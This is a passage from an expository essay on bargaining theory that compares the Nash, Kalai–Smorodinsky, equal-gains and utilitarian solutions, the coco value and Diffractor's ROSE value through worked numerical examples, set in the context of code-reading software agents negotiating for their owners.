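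The economist John Harsanyi derived the sum from assumptions about preferences over lotteries. Suppose that each person's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. We can take all the weights to be positive if the group also prefers one option to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference. Equal weights also require a common unit of utility and a symmetry assumption. Harsanyi took the probabilities in the lotteries as given, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that his results do not extend well to Leonard Savage's theory, in which probabilities come from each person's own preferences.

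Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, examines how the timing of bargaining affects the outcome. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of our two players takes the role of player I. If they bargain after the toss, each gets an average of 4.1 tickets under equal gains, 5.1 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, 5.65 under Nash and 6.0 under the utilitarian solution. If they bargain before the toss, the problem is symmetric and all four rules give each player 6.0, so timing makes a difference under every rule except the utilitarian solution.

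Myerson calls this property linearity and proves that any efficient rule with it maximises a weighted sum of payoffs. Suppose the agents will face one of two problems, and their rule trades off their payoffs at a different rate in each. Before they know which problem they will face, both could gain from a plan that gives player I more in the problem where this lowers player II's payoff only a little, and compensates player II in the other. An efficient rule leaves no such gain, so it must use the same rate in every problem. If the rule is also symmetric, the rate is one to one. Myerson also considers a weaker condition, concavity, under which bargaining early may help an agent but never hurts it. Together with efficiency and independence, concavity allows only utilitarian and egalitarian rules.

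The utilitarian solution maximizes the total gain, so it can allow several different divisions, including some that leave one side worse off than with no trade. Nash's example of Bill and Jack shows both problems. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and gets everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a total of 17. The largest possible total is 18, which requires leaving the ball with Bill, because he values it at 2 and Jack values it at 1. But the whip, the bat and the hat are each worth 2 to both men, so moving them changes who gains without changing the total. The men could therefore reach 18 with gains of 14 for Bill and 4 for Jack, 18 and 0, or 20 and −2.

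So the rule may leave a tie, and because it ignores the disagreement point, it may pick a division that one agent would reject. Restricting the choice to divisions that neither agent finds worse than disagreement solves the second problem. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that for two agents, the rules that satisfy linearity and weak efficiency are exactly the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

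### When the solutions agree

If two people can split $10 however they like, have utility linear in money and get nothing if they disagree, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions all give them $5 each. The utilitarian solution allows any efficient split, including this one, because the total is always the same. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, point out that most bargaining experiments use a fixed sum like this, so their subjects never have to choose between equality and the largest total. If one person had an outside option worth $2, the first three solutions would all give that person $6 and the other $4.

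In a symmetric problem, only one efficient division gives equal payoffs, so every rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry picks it. The other axioms can make a difference only when the feasible set is asymmetric. Kıbrıs illustrates this with the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over the country's tariff t, a number between 0 and 1. The Union wants a low tariff, the country wants a high one, and both get 0 if they disagree. The table shows the tariff each rule chooses.

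| Payoffs (Union, country) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − t, t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | any |
| √(1 − t), √t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 − t, √t | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 2(1 − t), t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |

The square root represents risk aversion. When both sides are equally risk-averse, the problem is still symmetric. When only the country is risk-averse, all four solutions give a tariff below 0.5, but by different amounts. The last row describes the same preferences as the first, with the Union's utility in a different unit. Changing the unit doesn't affect the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, but it moves the equal-gains and utilitarian solutions in opposite directions.

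In some asymmetric problems, only some of the solutions agree. In the concert game, with payoffs of (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both pick the coin toss, while the equal-gains solution picks Stravinsky and the utilitarian solution picks Bach.

The Nash solution is more closely related to equal gains and the utilitarian sum. In the units of Nash's proof, the Nash solution is (1, 1), which gives equal gains and has the largest sum, so there is always a choice of units in which all three solutions pick the same division. In other units they can pick different divisions, and *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves formal versions of the claim in its title. In the four-division example, the Nash division (8.4, 2.9) lies between the equal-gains division (4.1, 4.1) and the utilitarian division (9.9, 2.1), and is much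 closer to the utilitarian one.

Economists have proposed many other rules. Kıbrıs describes one that picks the feasible division nearest to (a₁, a₂). In our example, that division is about (8.8, 2.7). *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) derives another rule from five axioms it calls classical and uncontroversial. When there are two agents, this rule gives each agent half of its best payoff and then divides what remains equally. In the four-division example, the players would start from (5, 2.5) and end at about (6.1, 3.6).

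The table below compares the four main solutions. The entries for the utilitarian solution assume that it breaks ties in favour of equal payoffs.

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Weak form only | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
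| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Linearity | No | No | No | Yes |
| No agent gets less than its disagreement payoff | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

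## Which axioms are disputed, and what turns on each?

Each of the four rules violates at least one axiom that another satisfies, so a programmer who chooses a rule also chooses which axioms to give up. Economists have argued longest about whether options that nobody picks should affect the division, and whether a rule may compare one agent's gains with the other's. They also disagree about symmetry, although all four rules satisfy it.

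### Should options that nobody picks affect the division?

Kıbrıs motivates independence of irrelevant alternatives by imagining two agents who agree on a division, then discover that some of the other options were never available. Their chosen division is still available, so they should keep it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates this axiom. The previous section's cap of 8.4 tickets on player I's payoff removes only divisions that the solution would not have picked, yet it reduces player I's share from 6.8 tickets to about 6.04.

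R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave an early reply in 1957. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report it, changing the most a player can get may change that player's "levels of aspiration", and therefore the agreement. Before the cap, 6.8 tickets was 68% of player I's maximum, and 3.4 was 68% of player II's. After the cap, 6.8 is 81% of player I's maximum, while player II is still at 68%. If an agreement is a compromise between two aspirations, player II is now conceding more than player I. The new division restores the balance by giving each player 72% of their maximum.

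The two sides may be answering different questions. Independence is plausible for one person's choices, since someone who prefers the fish to everything else on the menu has no reason to switch when the soup runs out. *Fair Bargains* defends the Nash solution as fair but doubts that independence is a compelling requirement of fair arbitration. It quotes Binmore's 1992 remark that other sets of axioms make more sense for that purpose.

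Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted a rule that would not penalise a player when the options improve in its favour. The Nash solution can penalise a player in this case. For example, when the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both pick (0.75, 0.75). New options then expand the set, replacing the corner at (0.75, 0.75) with one at (1, 0.7). Whatever player I gets, player II can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. If player I gets 0.9, the most player II can get rises from 0.3 to 0.73. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so player II's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players about 0.77.

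A defender of Nash can answer that the new options also favour player I, and by more than they favour player II. Moving from (0.77, 0.77) to (1, 0.7) raises player I's payoff by 30% and lowers player II's by 9%. Under the Nash solution, a trade is an improvement if one side's percentage gain exceeds the other's percentage loss. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rules this trade out because each player's best payoff is still 1. The two solutions therefore differ on whether a player's claim depends on the highest payoff it could have had or only on the trades available near the agreement.

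The choice between the axioms matters in practice if agents can add or remove options before they bargain, because each axiom protects against a different kind of tampering. Suppose player II could make every corner between the axes unreachable except (6.8, 3.4). It would gain half a ticket under the Nash solution and nothing under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, where it would gain 0.2 tickets by imposing the cap instead. Player I could also gain under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, by finding an option that pays it 13 tickets and player II none. Neither player expects to use this option, but it raises player I's best payoff from 10 to 13 and so moves the solution to about (7.9, 3.0). Neither the cap nor the new option changes the Nash solution.

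The dispute covers only some unused options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find compelling the weaker condition that adding or removing an option should make no difference if some alternative is better for everyone. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also satisfies this condition if the disagreement point stays fixed, because such options cannot raise anyone's best payoff.

Nalebuff (2019) narrows the range further. Nash's axioms give one result if the parties think in terms of gains over no agreement, and another if they think in terms of sacrifices from an ideal. Nalebuff looks for rules that give the same result either way, and restricts independence to sets in which every option is at least as good as disagreement for both parties and none exceeds either party's ideal. If we rescale the payoffs so that each party's largest gain is 1, any such rule must pick a division between the one with the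 largest sum and the best one with equal gains. In our example, the rescaled sum is largest at (8.4, 2.9), where it is 1.42, just above the 1.41 at (9.9, 2.1). The rescaled gains are equal at (6.8, 3.4). The range therefore runs from the Kalai–Smorodinsky division to the Nash division, and the other two corners fall outside it. But Nalebuff's argument doesn't establish which end is right, since a modified symmetry axiom leads to one and an axiom of reciprocity to the other.

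The equal-gains solution satisfies both independence and strong monotonicity, so an agent that adopts it does not have to choose between them. But the agent then needs a common unit for both agents' payoffs.

### Can a rule compare one agent's gain with the other's?

Doubling all of player II's utilities changes the equal-gains and utilitarian solutions but not the other two. Nobody's preferences have changed, so defenders of scale invariance conclude that the division should not change either. A rule that depends on the units also rewards whoever chooses them. Under equal gains, player II would want to make its numbers smaller, since halving them would give it 4.5 tickets and player I 2.3. Under the utilitarian solution, it would want to make them larger.

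The opposing argument is that comparing the two owners' stakes often seems to matter. If one agent is bargaining for a medicine that its owner needs and the other for slightly better coffee, most people would want to know this before dividing anything. A scale-free rule gives the same answer when we swap the owners' stakes, as long as the utility curves have the same shape. Schelling (1980), in an essay first published in 1959, observes that Nash's theory does more than omit such comparisons, since it treats the exchange rate between two people's utilities as arbitrary in principle. He sees little merit in a theory that relies on our being unable to compare utilities if we could compare them, even with difficulty. He suggests that an arbitrator might measure utility in some psychological way or settle on a convention.

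Reading two agents' utility functions doesn't reveal a common unit for comparing them, because each program would make the same choices if its programmer rescaled every number in its function. The code shows how each agent ranks every lottery, which is all that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions need, but not whether one point in the first program is worth as much as one point in the second. Even if two copies of the same software both score outcomes from 0 to 100, a score of 100 could stand for a life saved in one copy and a minute saved in the other.

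### Normalisation and convenient utility functions

One could instead construct a common unit by rescaling each agent's utilities so that some measure of their spread is the same for everyone (normalisation), and then choose the option with the largest sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss two such measures, the range from worst to best and the standard deviation. With either one, the result depends on which options are on the list.

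They illustrate this with a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals have moral status, and whose two moral theories we can treat as two agents. Three proposals are worth 10, 20 and 15 on the theory that counts animals, and 10, 0 and 9 on the theory that counts only humans. If we give the theories equal weight and divide each one's values by its range, the third proposal wins with a total of 2.4, against 2.0 for each of the others. Then a fourth applicant asks for money to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals, which is worth −50 on the first theory and 0 on the second. Nobody would fund this, but it widens the first theory's range from 10 to 70, so that theory counts for a seventh as much as before, and the first proposal now beats the third by 1.14 to 1.11. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread among efficient options only. That removes the rat study's influence,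 but an efficient option that nobody picks could still change the scale.

*Gains from trade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a scale based on power. Each agent's utility is 0 at the default outcome and 1 if it could control all of the other's decisions, and the agents maximise the sum. In the post's example, one agent is a slug that owns one leaf and the other is a republic that spans a galaxy. The slug would gain an enormous amount from controlling the republic, so the rescaling shrinks the slug's utilities, but it magnifies the republic's because the republic would gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug. The republic therefore dominates the sum, as the post's author thinks it should. In the four-division example, if control would bring the players their best payoffs of 10 and 5, the rule picks (8.4, 2.9).

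Commenters on the post found that a very small difference in power could give one party everything. Suppose Alice has 1.01 units of a resource, Carol has 1.00, and each values the resource in proportion to its quantity. Alice would gain slightly less from controlling Carol than Carol would from controlling Alice, so each unit counts for slightly more in Alice's rescaled utility, and Alice gets all of the resource. Alice should then refuse a gift of 1 unit that comes with 1.02 units for Carol, because Carol would become richer than Alice and get everything instead. The author accepts that a party can end up worse off than with no deal, but argues that agents who know nothing about their future partners would still gain on average. A commenter replies that most agents have a rough idea of how their power compares with others'.

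According to the same comment, agents would gain by modifying their own utility functions, and another case in the discussion shows how. Alice and Bob have one unit each. Alice values all units equally, but Bob values further units only a ninth as much as his first, and places no value on anything beyond a total of 1.9. Controlling Alice would therefore raise Bob's utility by only 0.1, so the rule multiplies Bob's utilities by ten. Each further unit then counts 10/9 for Bob and 1 for Alice, so Bob ends up with 1.9 units. An owner who wanted more of the resource would benefit from building an agent with Bob's preferences.

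Rules that need no common unit can also tempt an owner to change its agent's utility function. Kıbrıs reports that an agent's payoff under the Nash solution rises when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. In the tariff negotiation from the previous section, a risk-averse country whose utility is √t gets a tariff of 0.33. If it sent an agent with utility t to negotiate in its place, the tariff would be 0.50, and the country's own utility would rise from 0.58 to 0.71. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the same substitution raises the tariff from 0.38 to 0.50. Scale invariance stops an owner from gaining by multiplying its agent's utilities by a constant, but not by changing the shape of the utility curve. Transparency may strengthen the incentive, because the other side can see that the agent really does act on the less risk-averse function and so can't dismiss it as a bluff.

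### What side payments add

If the agents can pay each other, they may not need to agree on a unit of utility. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, another forum post, describes Alice and Bob dividing 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can only divide tokens, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give them 50 each, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. Both would do better if Bob took all the tokens, exchanged them for $1 billion, and paid Alice part of it. If Bob can pay Alice, both solutions give each of them $500 million.

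The post argues that a set of token splits leaves out important information, because after rescaling it looks the same whether Alice's tokens are worth a cent or $10 million. Side payments show how much Bob would give up to make Alice better off by a given amount. This seems to me more a criticism of the problem description than of scale invariance, since the scale-free rules find the better outcome once the feasible set includes the payments.

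The method works fully only if both agents value money in proportion to its amount and have enough of it to pay for any move along the efficient edge. Then the edge is a straight line, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions (with gains counted in money) all choose the largest total and split it equally. If our two players could transfer tickets, they would choose the largest total, at (9.9, 2.1), and player I would give player II 3.9 tickets, leaving them at (6, 6). Player II would get more than the 5 tickets it could get at most without transfers. But player I would get less than the 8.4 or 6.8 tickets that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give it without transfers, so it might prefer to rule transfers out. It could also propose that they first settle on (8.4, 2.9) and then split only the 0.7 extra tickets that transfers make possible, which gives (8.75, 3.25).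 So even though the three solutions agree once transfers are allowed, the players can still disagree about whether to use transfers to equalize the whole total or only to share the tickets they add.

Commenters raised the same problem about Alice and Bob. One argued that Alice shouldn't get half, because she would also get $500 million if both could exchange tokens at Bob's rate, so the split gives Bob no credit for his better rate. The post's author replied that the money depends equally on both of them, since either can block the deal, and that Bob got his better rate by luck. If Bob had paid for it, the author would reimburse him first. The author also concedes that bids reveal how much people value things only if everyone has enough money to bid. A poor person's low offer for a medicine is weak evidence of how much they need it.

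Agents can sometimes compensate each other without money, by giving way on one issue in return for another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe two moral theories that disagree on two decisions. Each theory has high stakes in a different decision and low stakes in the other. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, the Nash solution is a coin toss both times, and each theory gets 0 on average. If they bargain over both together, each theory gets its preferred option on its high-stakes decision, and each gets 9 out of a possible 10. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a problem for the Nash solution, because the result depends on how one groups the decisions. For two agents that can read each other's priorities, it is also a reason to bargain over as many issues as possible together.

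### Must equal positions bring equal shares?

Symmetry matters even in the asymmetric four-division example, because Nash's proof uses it to establish equal division in a symmetric triangle, then applies the same division to the set inside that triangle.

Harsanyi defended the axiom as a consequence of rationality. He argued that two parties in identical positions will share equally, because neither would grant the other better terms than it would receive in the other's place. In *Rationality Postulates for Bargaining Solutions in Cooperative and in Non-Cooperative Games* (1962), he added several similar requirements, including consistency in what rational players expect of each other, and derived a determinate solution for every known class of games.

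Schelling replies with an example in which two players can share $100 if they agree how to divide it. Dollars are proportional to utility, and both players know this. They readily agree on $80 for A and $20 for B. B accepts $20 because B expects A to hold out for $80 and knows that A expects B to accept. A has matching expectations. Both players' beliefs are correct, and B would get nothing by insisting on $50, so it is hard to say what mistake either player makes. One could define rational players as those who split equally, but then symmetry is an extra assumption and doesn't follow from rationality.

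Schelling considers the objection that two people could settle on the same unequal split of $100 only by luck, since there are 9,999 ways to divide it to the nearest cent with something for each player. He answers that they need a clue, and that the equal split is only one possibility. A notice on a blackboard or news of how two earlier players divided their money would also do. When the players have only the mathematics to go on, he thinks symmetry may well be the best clue, but the mathematics may offer several. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had proposed a bargaining solution that conflicts with Nash's, which Schelling took as a sign that mathematicians might not agree enough about what is natural to pick the same point.

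The argument over symmetry extends to political philosophy, where contractarians try to derive justice from a bargain among rational people. Thrasher (2013), in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice*, argues that symmetry is a substantive constraint, and that contractarians who use it to reach a unique answer have abandoned their aim of deriving justice from rationality. Thoma (2015), in *Bargaining and the impartiality of the social contract*, offers a derivation of symmetry without moral assumptions. Schelling's story shows that rational players can accept an unequal split when both expect it, but not that they would come to expect one without some difference between them to base it on.

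A label can supply such a difference between computer programs. Suppose two people submit copies of the same program, which demands $80 if it is player I and $20 if player II. Each copy accepts in one role the terms it would impose in the other, so it meets Harsanyi's condition about concessions, but the split is still unequal.

### Weighted Nash solutions

Dropping symmetry leaves the weighted Nash solutions from the previous section, in which the exponents on the two gains are the weights. In the four-division example, each corner is the solution for a range of weights.

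| Player I's weight | Division |
|---|---|
| 0.18 to 0.21 | (4.1, 4.1) |
| 0.34 to 0.38 | (6.8, 3.4) |
| 0.48 to 0.61 | (8.4, 2.9) |
| 0.72 to 0.99 | (9.9, 2.1) |

Weights between these ranges give points on the edges between the corners. Players who disagree slightly about the weights may still agree on the division if both weights fall in the same range, as 0.5 and 0.6 do. But every efficient division that gives both players something is the answer for some weight, so without a way to choose the weight, the remaining axioms rule out almost no efficient divisions.

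Giving each agent equal weight, the obvious choice, requires deciding who counts as one agent. Suppose player I arrives as two identical copies with the same interests, and each copy gets the same weight as player II. Player I's side then has two-thirds of the total weight, and the solution moves from (8.4, 2.9) to about (9.2, 2.5). This would be an easy way to gain, because software is easy to copy. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that weighted solutions avoid the problem if the copies divide the original weight between them, because xᵅxᵝ = xᵅ⁺ᵝ. But two agents acting for different owners have nothing like a person's confidence in moral theories to set their weights. They could argue for weighting by the number of people each represents, by the resources each controls, or equally by owner.

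### Where transparency helps

Transparency helps most with disputes about facts. If player I says it could get 13 tickets, player II may be able to check whether that option exists, which makes it harder for player I to influence the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by inventing options. But player II can't learn from the code whether a real option that nobody will use should strengthen player I's claim.

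By reading each other's code, the agents can learn whether they both value some resource in proportion to its quantity, and at what rate each would trade it for other things. If they do, and have enough of it to make side payments, they can compare their gains in that resource, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions all give the same division. Without such a resource, reading the code doesn't settle the exchange rate between their utilities.

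Reading the code can also show that two programs are copies of each other, or that one of them gives its owner a weight of 0.7. The other owner can then predict what that program will demand, but still has no reason to accept 0.7 as the right weight.

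## How much should threats count?

So far the disagreement point has been fixed. In the four-division example, players who fail to agree get no tickets, whatever they do. In most disputes, though, the outcome of a breakdown depends on what each side does next. Two firms that fail to agree on a merger can carry on as before or start a price war. Their plans for a breakdown can affect the terms of the merger even if the talks succeed, because most bargaining solutions measure each side's gain from the disagreement point.

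The table shows how much this can change in the four-division example.

| Disagreement point | Nash solution |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (8.4, 2.9) |
| (0, 1.5) | (6.8, 3.4) |
| (6, 0) | (9.9, 2.1) |

Suppose player II has a fallback worth 1.5 tickets and player I has none. If player I finds a way to destroy that fallback, the solution moves from (6.8, 3.4) to (8.4, 2.9), so player I gains 1.6 tickets without having to carry out the threat.

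### Nash's variable threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to such cases. Each player first binds itself to a threat, the strategy it will follow if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the players then divide the surplus from that point by the Nash solution. Both players foresee this, so each chooses its threat for its effect on the agreement, and may choose one it would hate to carry out. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, note that the equilibrium payoffs of this game are unique, so the model picks one division.

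To see what makes a threat effective, suppose the relevant stretch of the efficient edge is straight, and player II loses k units for each unit player I gains. Every point on it then satisfies kx₁ + x₂ = M for some constant M, and the Nash solution gives player I

x₁ = (M + k·d₁ − d₂) / 2k.

Player I therefore wants to maximize k·d₁ − d₂, and player II wants to minimize it. A threat works if carrying it out would reduce the other player's payoff more than the threatener's own, with k as the exchange rate between the two losses.

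The model relies heavily on commitment, since a player may not want to carry out its threat once the talks have failed. *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt, 1997) models the talks as alternating offers with a risk of breakdown, and also studies a version without commitment. Its results differ from the standard ones, which it can recover only with additional assumptions. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) applies Nash's reasoning to players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting.

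Programs that can read each other can commit to threats more easily, even if they meet only once, because a threat can be written as a line of code, as in program A.

### The coco value

If the players can pay each other, and both value money in proportion to its amount, then k is 1 and the theory reduces to a short formula. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. Let A and B be the two players' payoffs for each combination of actions. Then

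A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2

B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2.

The first term is the same for both players, so it describes a common-interest game. The second describes a zero-sum game. Each player's coco value is the highest payoff in the common-interest game plus that player's minimax payoff in the zero-sum game.

In Kalai and Kalai's main example, two hot-dog sellers, whom we can call Alice and Bob, each choose between selling at the airport, which has 40 customers a day, and the beach, which has 100. If both choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Alice makes $2 per customer and Bob makes $1.

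| Alice, Bob | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Common-interest part (each) | Zero-sum part (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | (40, 20) | 30 | (10, −10) |
| Airport, beach | (80, 100) | 90 | (−10, 10) |
| Beach, airport | (200, 40) | 120 | (80, −80) |
| Beach, beach | (100, 50) | 75 | (25, −25) |

The common-interest part is largest, at 120 each, when Alice sells at the beach and Bob at the airport. In the zero-sum part, Alice does better at the beach whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply is to go there too, so the value of this part is (25, −25). The coco value is therefore (120, 120) + (25, −25) = (145, 95). To reach it, Alice earns $200 at the beach, Bob earns $40 at the airport, and Alice pays Bob $55. A payment of $80 would leave them with equal amounts, but Alice pays $25 less because she has the stronger position in the zero-sum part.

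Nash's threats give the same answer. If the talks fail, both go to the beach and earn (100, 50). An agreement raises their total from 150 to 240, and they split the extra 90 equally. Nash, Howard Raiffa, Reinhard Selten, and Ehud Kalai with Robert Rosenthal had all proposed solutions for games with threats, some based on different bargaining solutions. Kalai and Kalai point out that all these proposals give the same result once side payments are possible.

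They also prove that the coco value is the only rule with the following properties.

- Efficiency: the players' total is as large as possible.
- Shift invariance: the same property that helps to single out the utilitarian solution.
- Payoff dominance: a player whose payoff is higher than the other's, whatever they do, gets at least as much as the other.
- Invariance to redundant strategies: removing an option that is equivalent to a random mixture of other options changes nothing.
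- Monotonicity in actions: a player never benefits from losing an option.
- Monotonicity in information: a player never benefits from knowing less.

The last axiom is necessary only when the players have private information. The hot-dog example shows how the other axioms lead to a single answer. Subtracting the coco value from all the payoffs turns (145, 95) into (0, 0) and makes the largest possible total 0. Suppose Bob then gets an extra option that pays (0, 0) whatever Alice does. The largest total is still 0 and Bob can't lose from having the option, so Alice can't gain from it.

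Next, we take away Alice's option of going to the airport. Losing this option can't benefit her either. At the beach, she gets 55 to Bob's −55, or −45 to his −45, or 0 to his 0. She never gets less than he does, so by payoff dominance she must get at least half of the total, which is 0. Since none of these changes could have helped her, she must also get at least 0 in the original game. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that Bob gets at least 0. Since the total is 0, both get exactly 0, which is (145, 95) in dollars.

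In a second version of the example, the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy days, and the two are equally likely. If neither seller knows the weather in advance, the coco value is still (145, 95). If only Bob knows, it is (145, 115). If only Alice knows, it is (175, 85), so her knowledge costs Bob $10 even though it raises the total by $20. Kalai and Kalai show how to get the sellers to share what they know. The sellers split their actual profits equally and make a separate payment to reflect their relative strength, so neither gains by lying about the forecast. If they already have their forecasts when they decide whether to take part, the general version of this scheme works only if everyone can see afterwards what each choice of location would have earned.

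Without side payments, the players have no common currency, but the slope of the efficient edge can supply an exchange rate between their payoffs. In the four-division example, using the units from Nash's proof, the coco value splits the largest total equally and gives (1, 1). In the original units this is the Nash division, (8.4, 2.9), which the players can reach without side payments. No choice of units makes the coco value equal any of the other three corners.

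*A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) splits bargaining solutions into parts in a similar way, states a coco axiom in terms of these parts, and proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant solution that satisfies the axiom. An agent that accepts the coco value when side payments are possible therefore has some reason to accept the Nash solution when they are not.

### Rewarding the power to do harm

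Bob's threat to sell at the beach is ordinary, since he would go there anyway if the talks failed. But the coco value also rewards threats that players would otherwise have no reason to carry out. In the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor objects that this encourages everyone to invent nastier ways of hurting each other. A player that acquires an option it doesn't care about, but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it.

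Suppose Bob gets a device that can do $60 of damage to Alice's cart at no cost to himself. The value of the zero-sum game to Alice falls from 25 to −5, and the coco value moves from (145, 95) to (115, 125). Bob gains $30 from a device he never uses. He would therefore be willing to spend up to $30 to build it, and Alice might do the same, even though neither device would increase hot dog sales.

The coco value does account for what carrying out a threat would cost the person making it. If using the device cost Bob $20, he would gain $20 instead of $30, and if it cost him $60, he would gain nothing. Kalai and Kalai contrast this with a common alternative, which separately calculates how much each player can secure for itself. In their example, the first player can either leave both players with 2 or reduce the second player's payoff to 0. If this punishment doesn't lower the first player's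 own payoff, both rules give (3, 1). If it would lower that payoff a great deal, the coco value is (2, 2), but the alternative still gives (3, 1).

Diffractor traces the problem to monotonicity in actions. Kalai and Kalai defend this axiom with an example of two neighbours who share a lawn. Whoever waters it gets 1 and the other gets 5, so they could agree that one waters it and the other pays 2, leaving each with 3. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the other would still rather water the lawn than let it die, so the neighbour with the broken sprinkler could refuse to pay and get 5. If a rule allowed this, each neighbour would want to break their own sprinkler first. The coco value is (3, 3) whether or not the sprinkler works. Kalai and Kalai concede that this may seem unfair if one neighbour owns the lawn and the other only enjoys looking at it.

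Diffractor's counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If your car never had a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. If you then install one, the opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time, so the extra option hurts you. Diffractor argues that we might pay a lot to someone who cannot help harming us but be unwilling to pay someone who could choose not to.

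One way to exclude empty threats is to require that the disagreement point be an equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan for a breakdown is its best response to the other's. Diffractor suggests using correlated equilibria, in which the players can base their actions on a shared random signal. For the hot-dog sellers, the result is still (145, 95), and Bob's device makes no difference if using it costs him even a cent. But many games have several equilibria. Chicken, for example, has different equilibria depending on which driver swerves, so the players would have to bargain over which to use as their fallback.

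A commenter on Diffractor's post defends threats by arguing that an agent that is free to choose its policy should choose the fallback that leads to the best result. An extreme fallback may do this because the other side will give way. The commenter adds, as a weaker point, that a rule based on equilibria would encourage agents to change their preferences before bargaining, to move the equilibrium closer to the threat they wanted to make.

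Another reply is that threats belong in an ideal account of bargaining, and that our dislike of them has another source. People's concern for one another is already part of their utility functions, but they also live under existing agreements, and talk of threats makes it seem as if all of these have dissolved and everyone has to start again. This may explain why threats feel wrong between neighbours, but it doesn't remove the incentive to spend money on weapons, which would be strongest between agents that have no earlier agreement to protect. Such agents could protect themselves individually, by refusing unfair demands or by adopting surrogate goals that divert threats from what they actually care about. They could also look for a common rule that rewards threats less.

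### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed such a rule, the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction). It gives up monotonicity in actions and satisfies a new axiom, threat resistance. Suppose every player gets buttons that, whatever else the players do, destroy some of another player's payoff without reducing the presser's own. Threat resistance requires that adding these buttons not change the result, however much payoff they can destroy.

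To calculate the ROSE value for two players who can pay each other, we imagine that one of them moves first and that the other then does whatever is best for itself. The first player can pay the second to respond differently. If u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs, a is the first player's action (possibly a random one) and b is the second player's response, the first player can secure

max over a of [ max over b of (u₁ + u₂) − max over b of u₂ ].

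The second player gets the rest of the largest possible total. We then repeat the calculation with the other player moving first and average the two results.

Suppose Alice moves first and goes to the beach. Bob would follow her and earn $50. She can instead pay him to go to the airport, leaving him with the same $50. Together they then earn $240, and she keeps $190. She would get only $80 by going to the airport herself, so this order of moves gives (190, 50).

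If Bob moves first and goes to the beach, Alice would follow and earn $100. He can instead pay her $20 to go to the airport, where she would earn only $80 without the payment. Their total is then $180, of which he keeps $80. Alice can do better by offering Bob the same $80 to take part in the best arrangement, which leaves her with $160. The payoffs when Bob moves first are therefore (160, 80), and the average over the two move orders is (175, 65).

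Alice pays Bob $25 under the ROSE value, instead of $55 under the coco value. If Alice is at the beach, Bob earns only $10 more by joining her than by going to the airport, but joining her costs her $100. The coco value gives him credit for much of this harm, and the ROSE value gives him less.

The next table adds two versions of Bob's device, neither of which costs him anything to use.

| Bob's options | Coco value | ROSE value |
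|---|---|---|
| Selling hot dogs only | (145, 95) | (175, 65) |
| Also doing $60 of damage wherever Alice is | (115, 125) | (175, 65) |
| Also doing $60 of damage if both are at the beach | (115, 125) | (165, 75) |

Diffractor proves that the ROSE value is threat-resistant, and the second row shows why. When Bob moves first and uses the device, the damage takes 60 off both their largest total and the amount Alice would get from her own best response. Bob can keep the difference between these two amounts, which stays the same.

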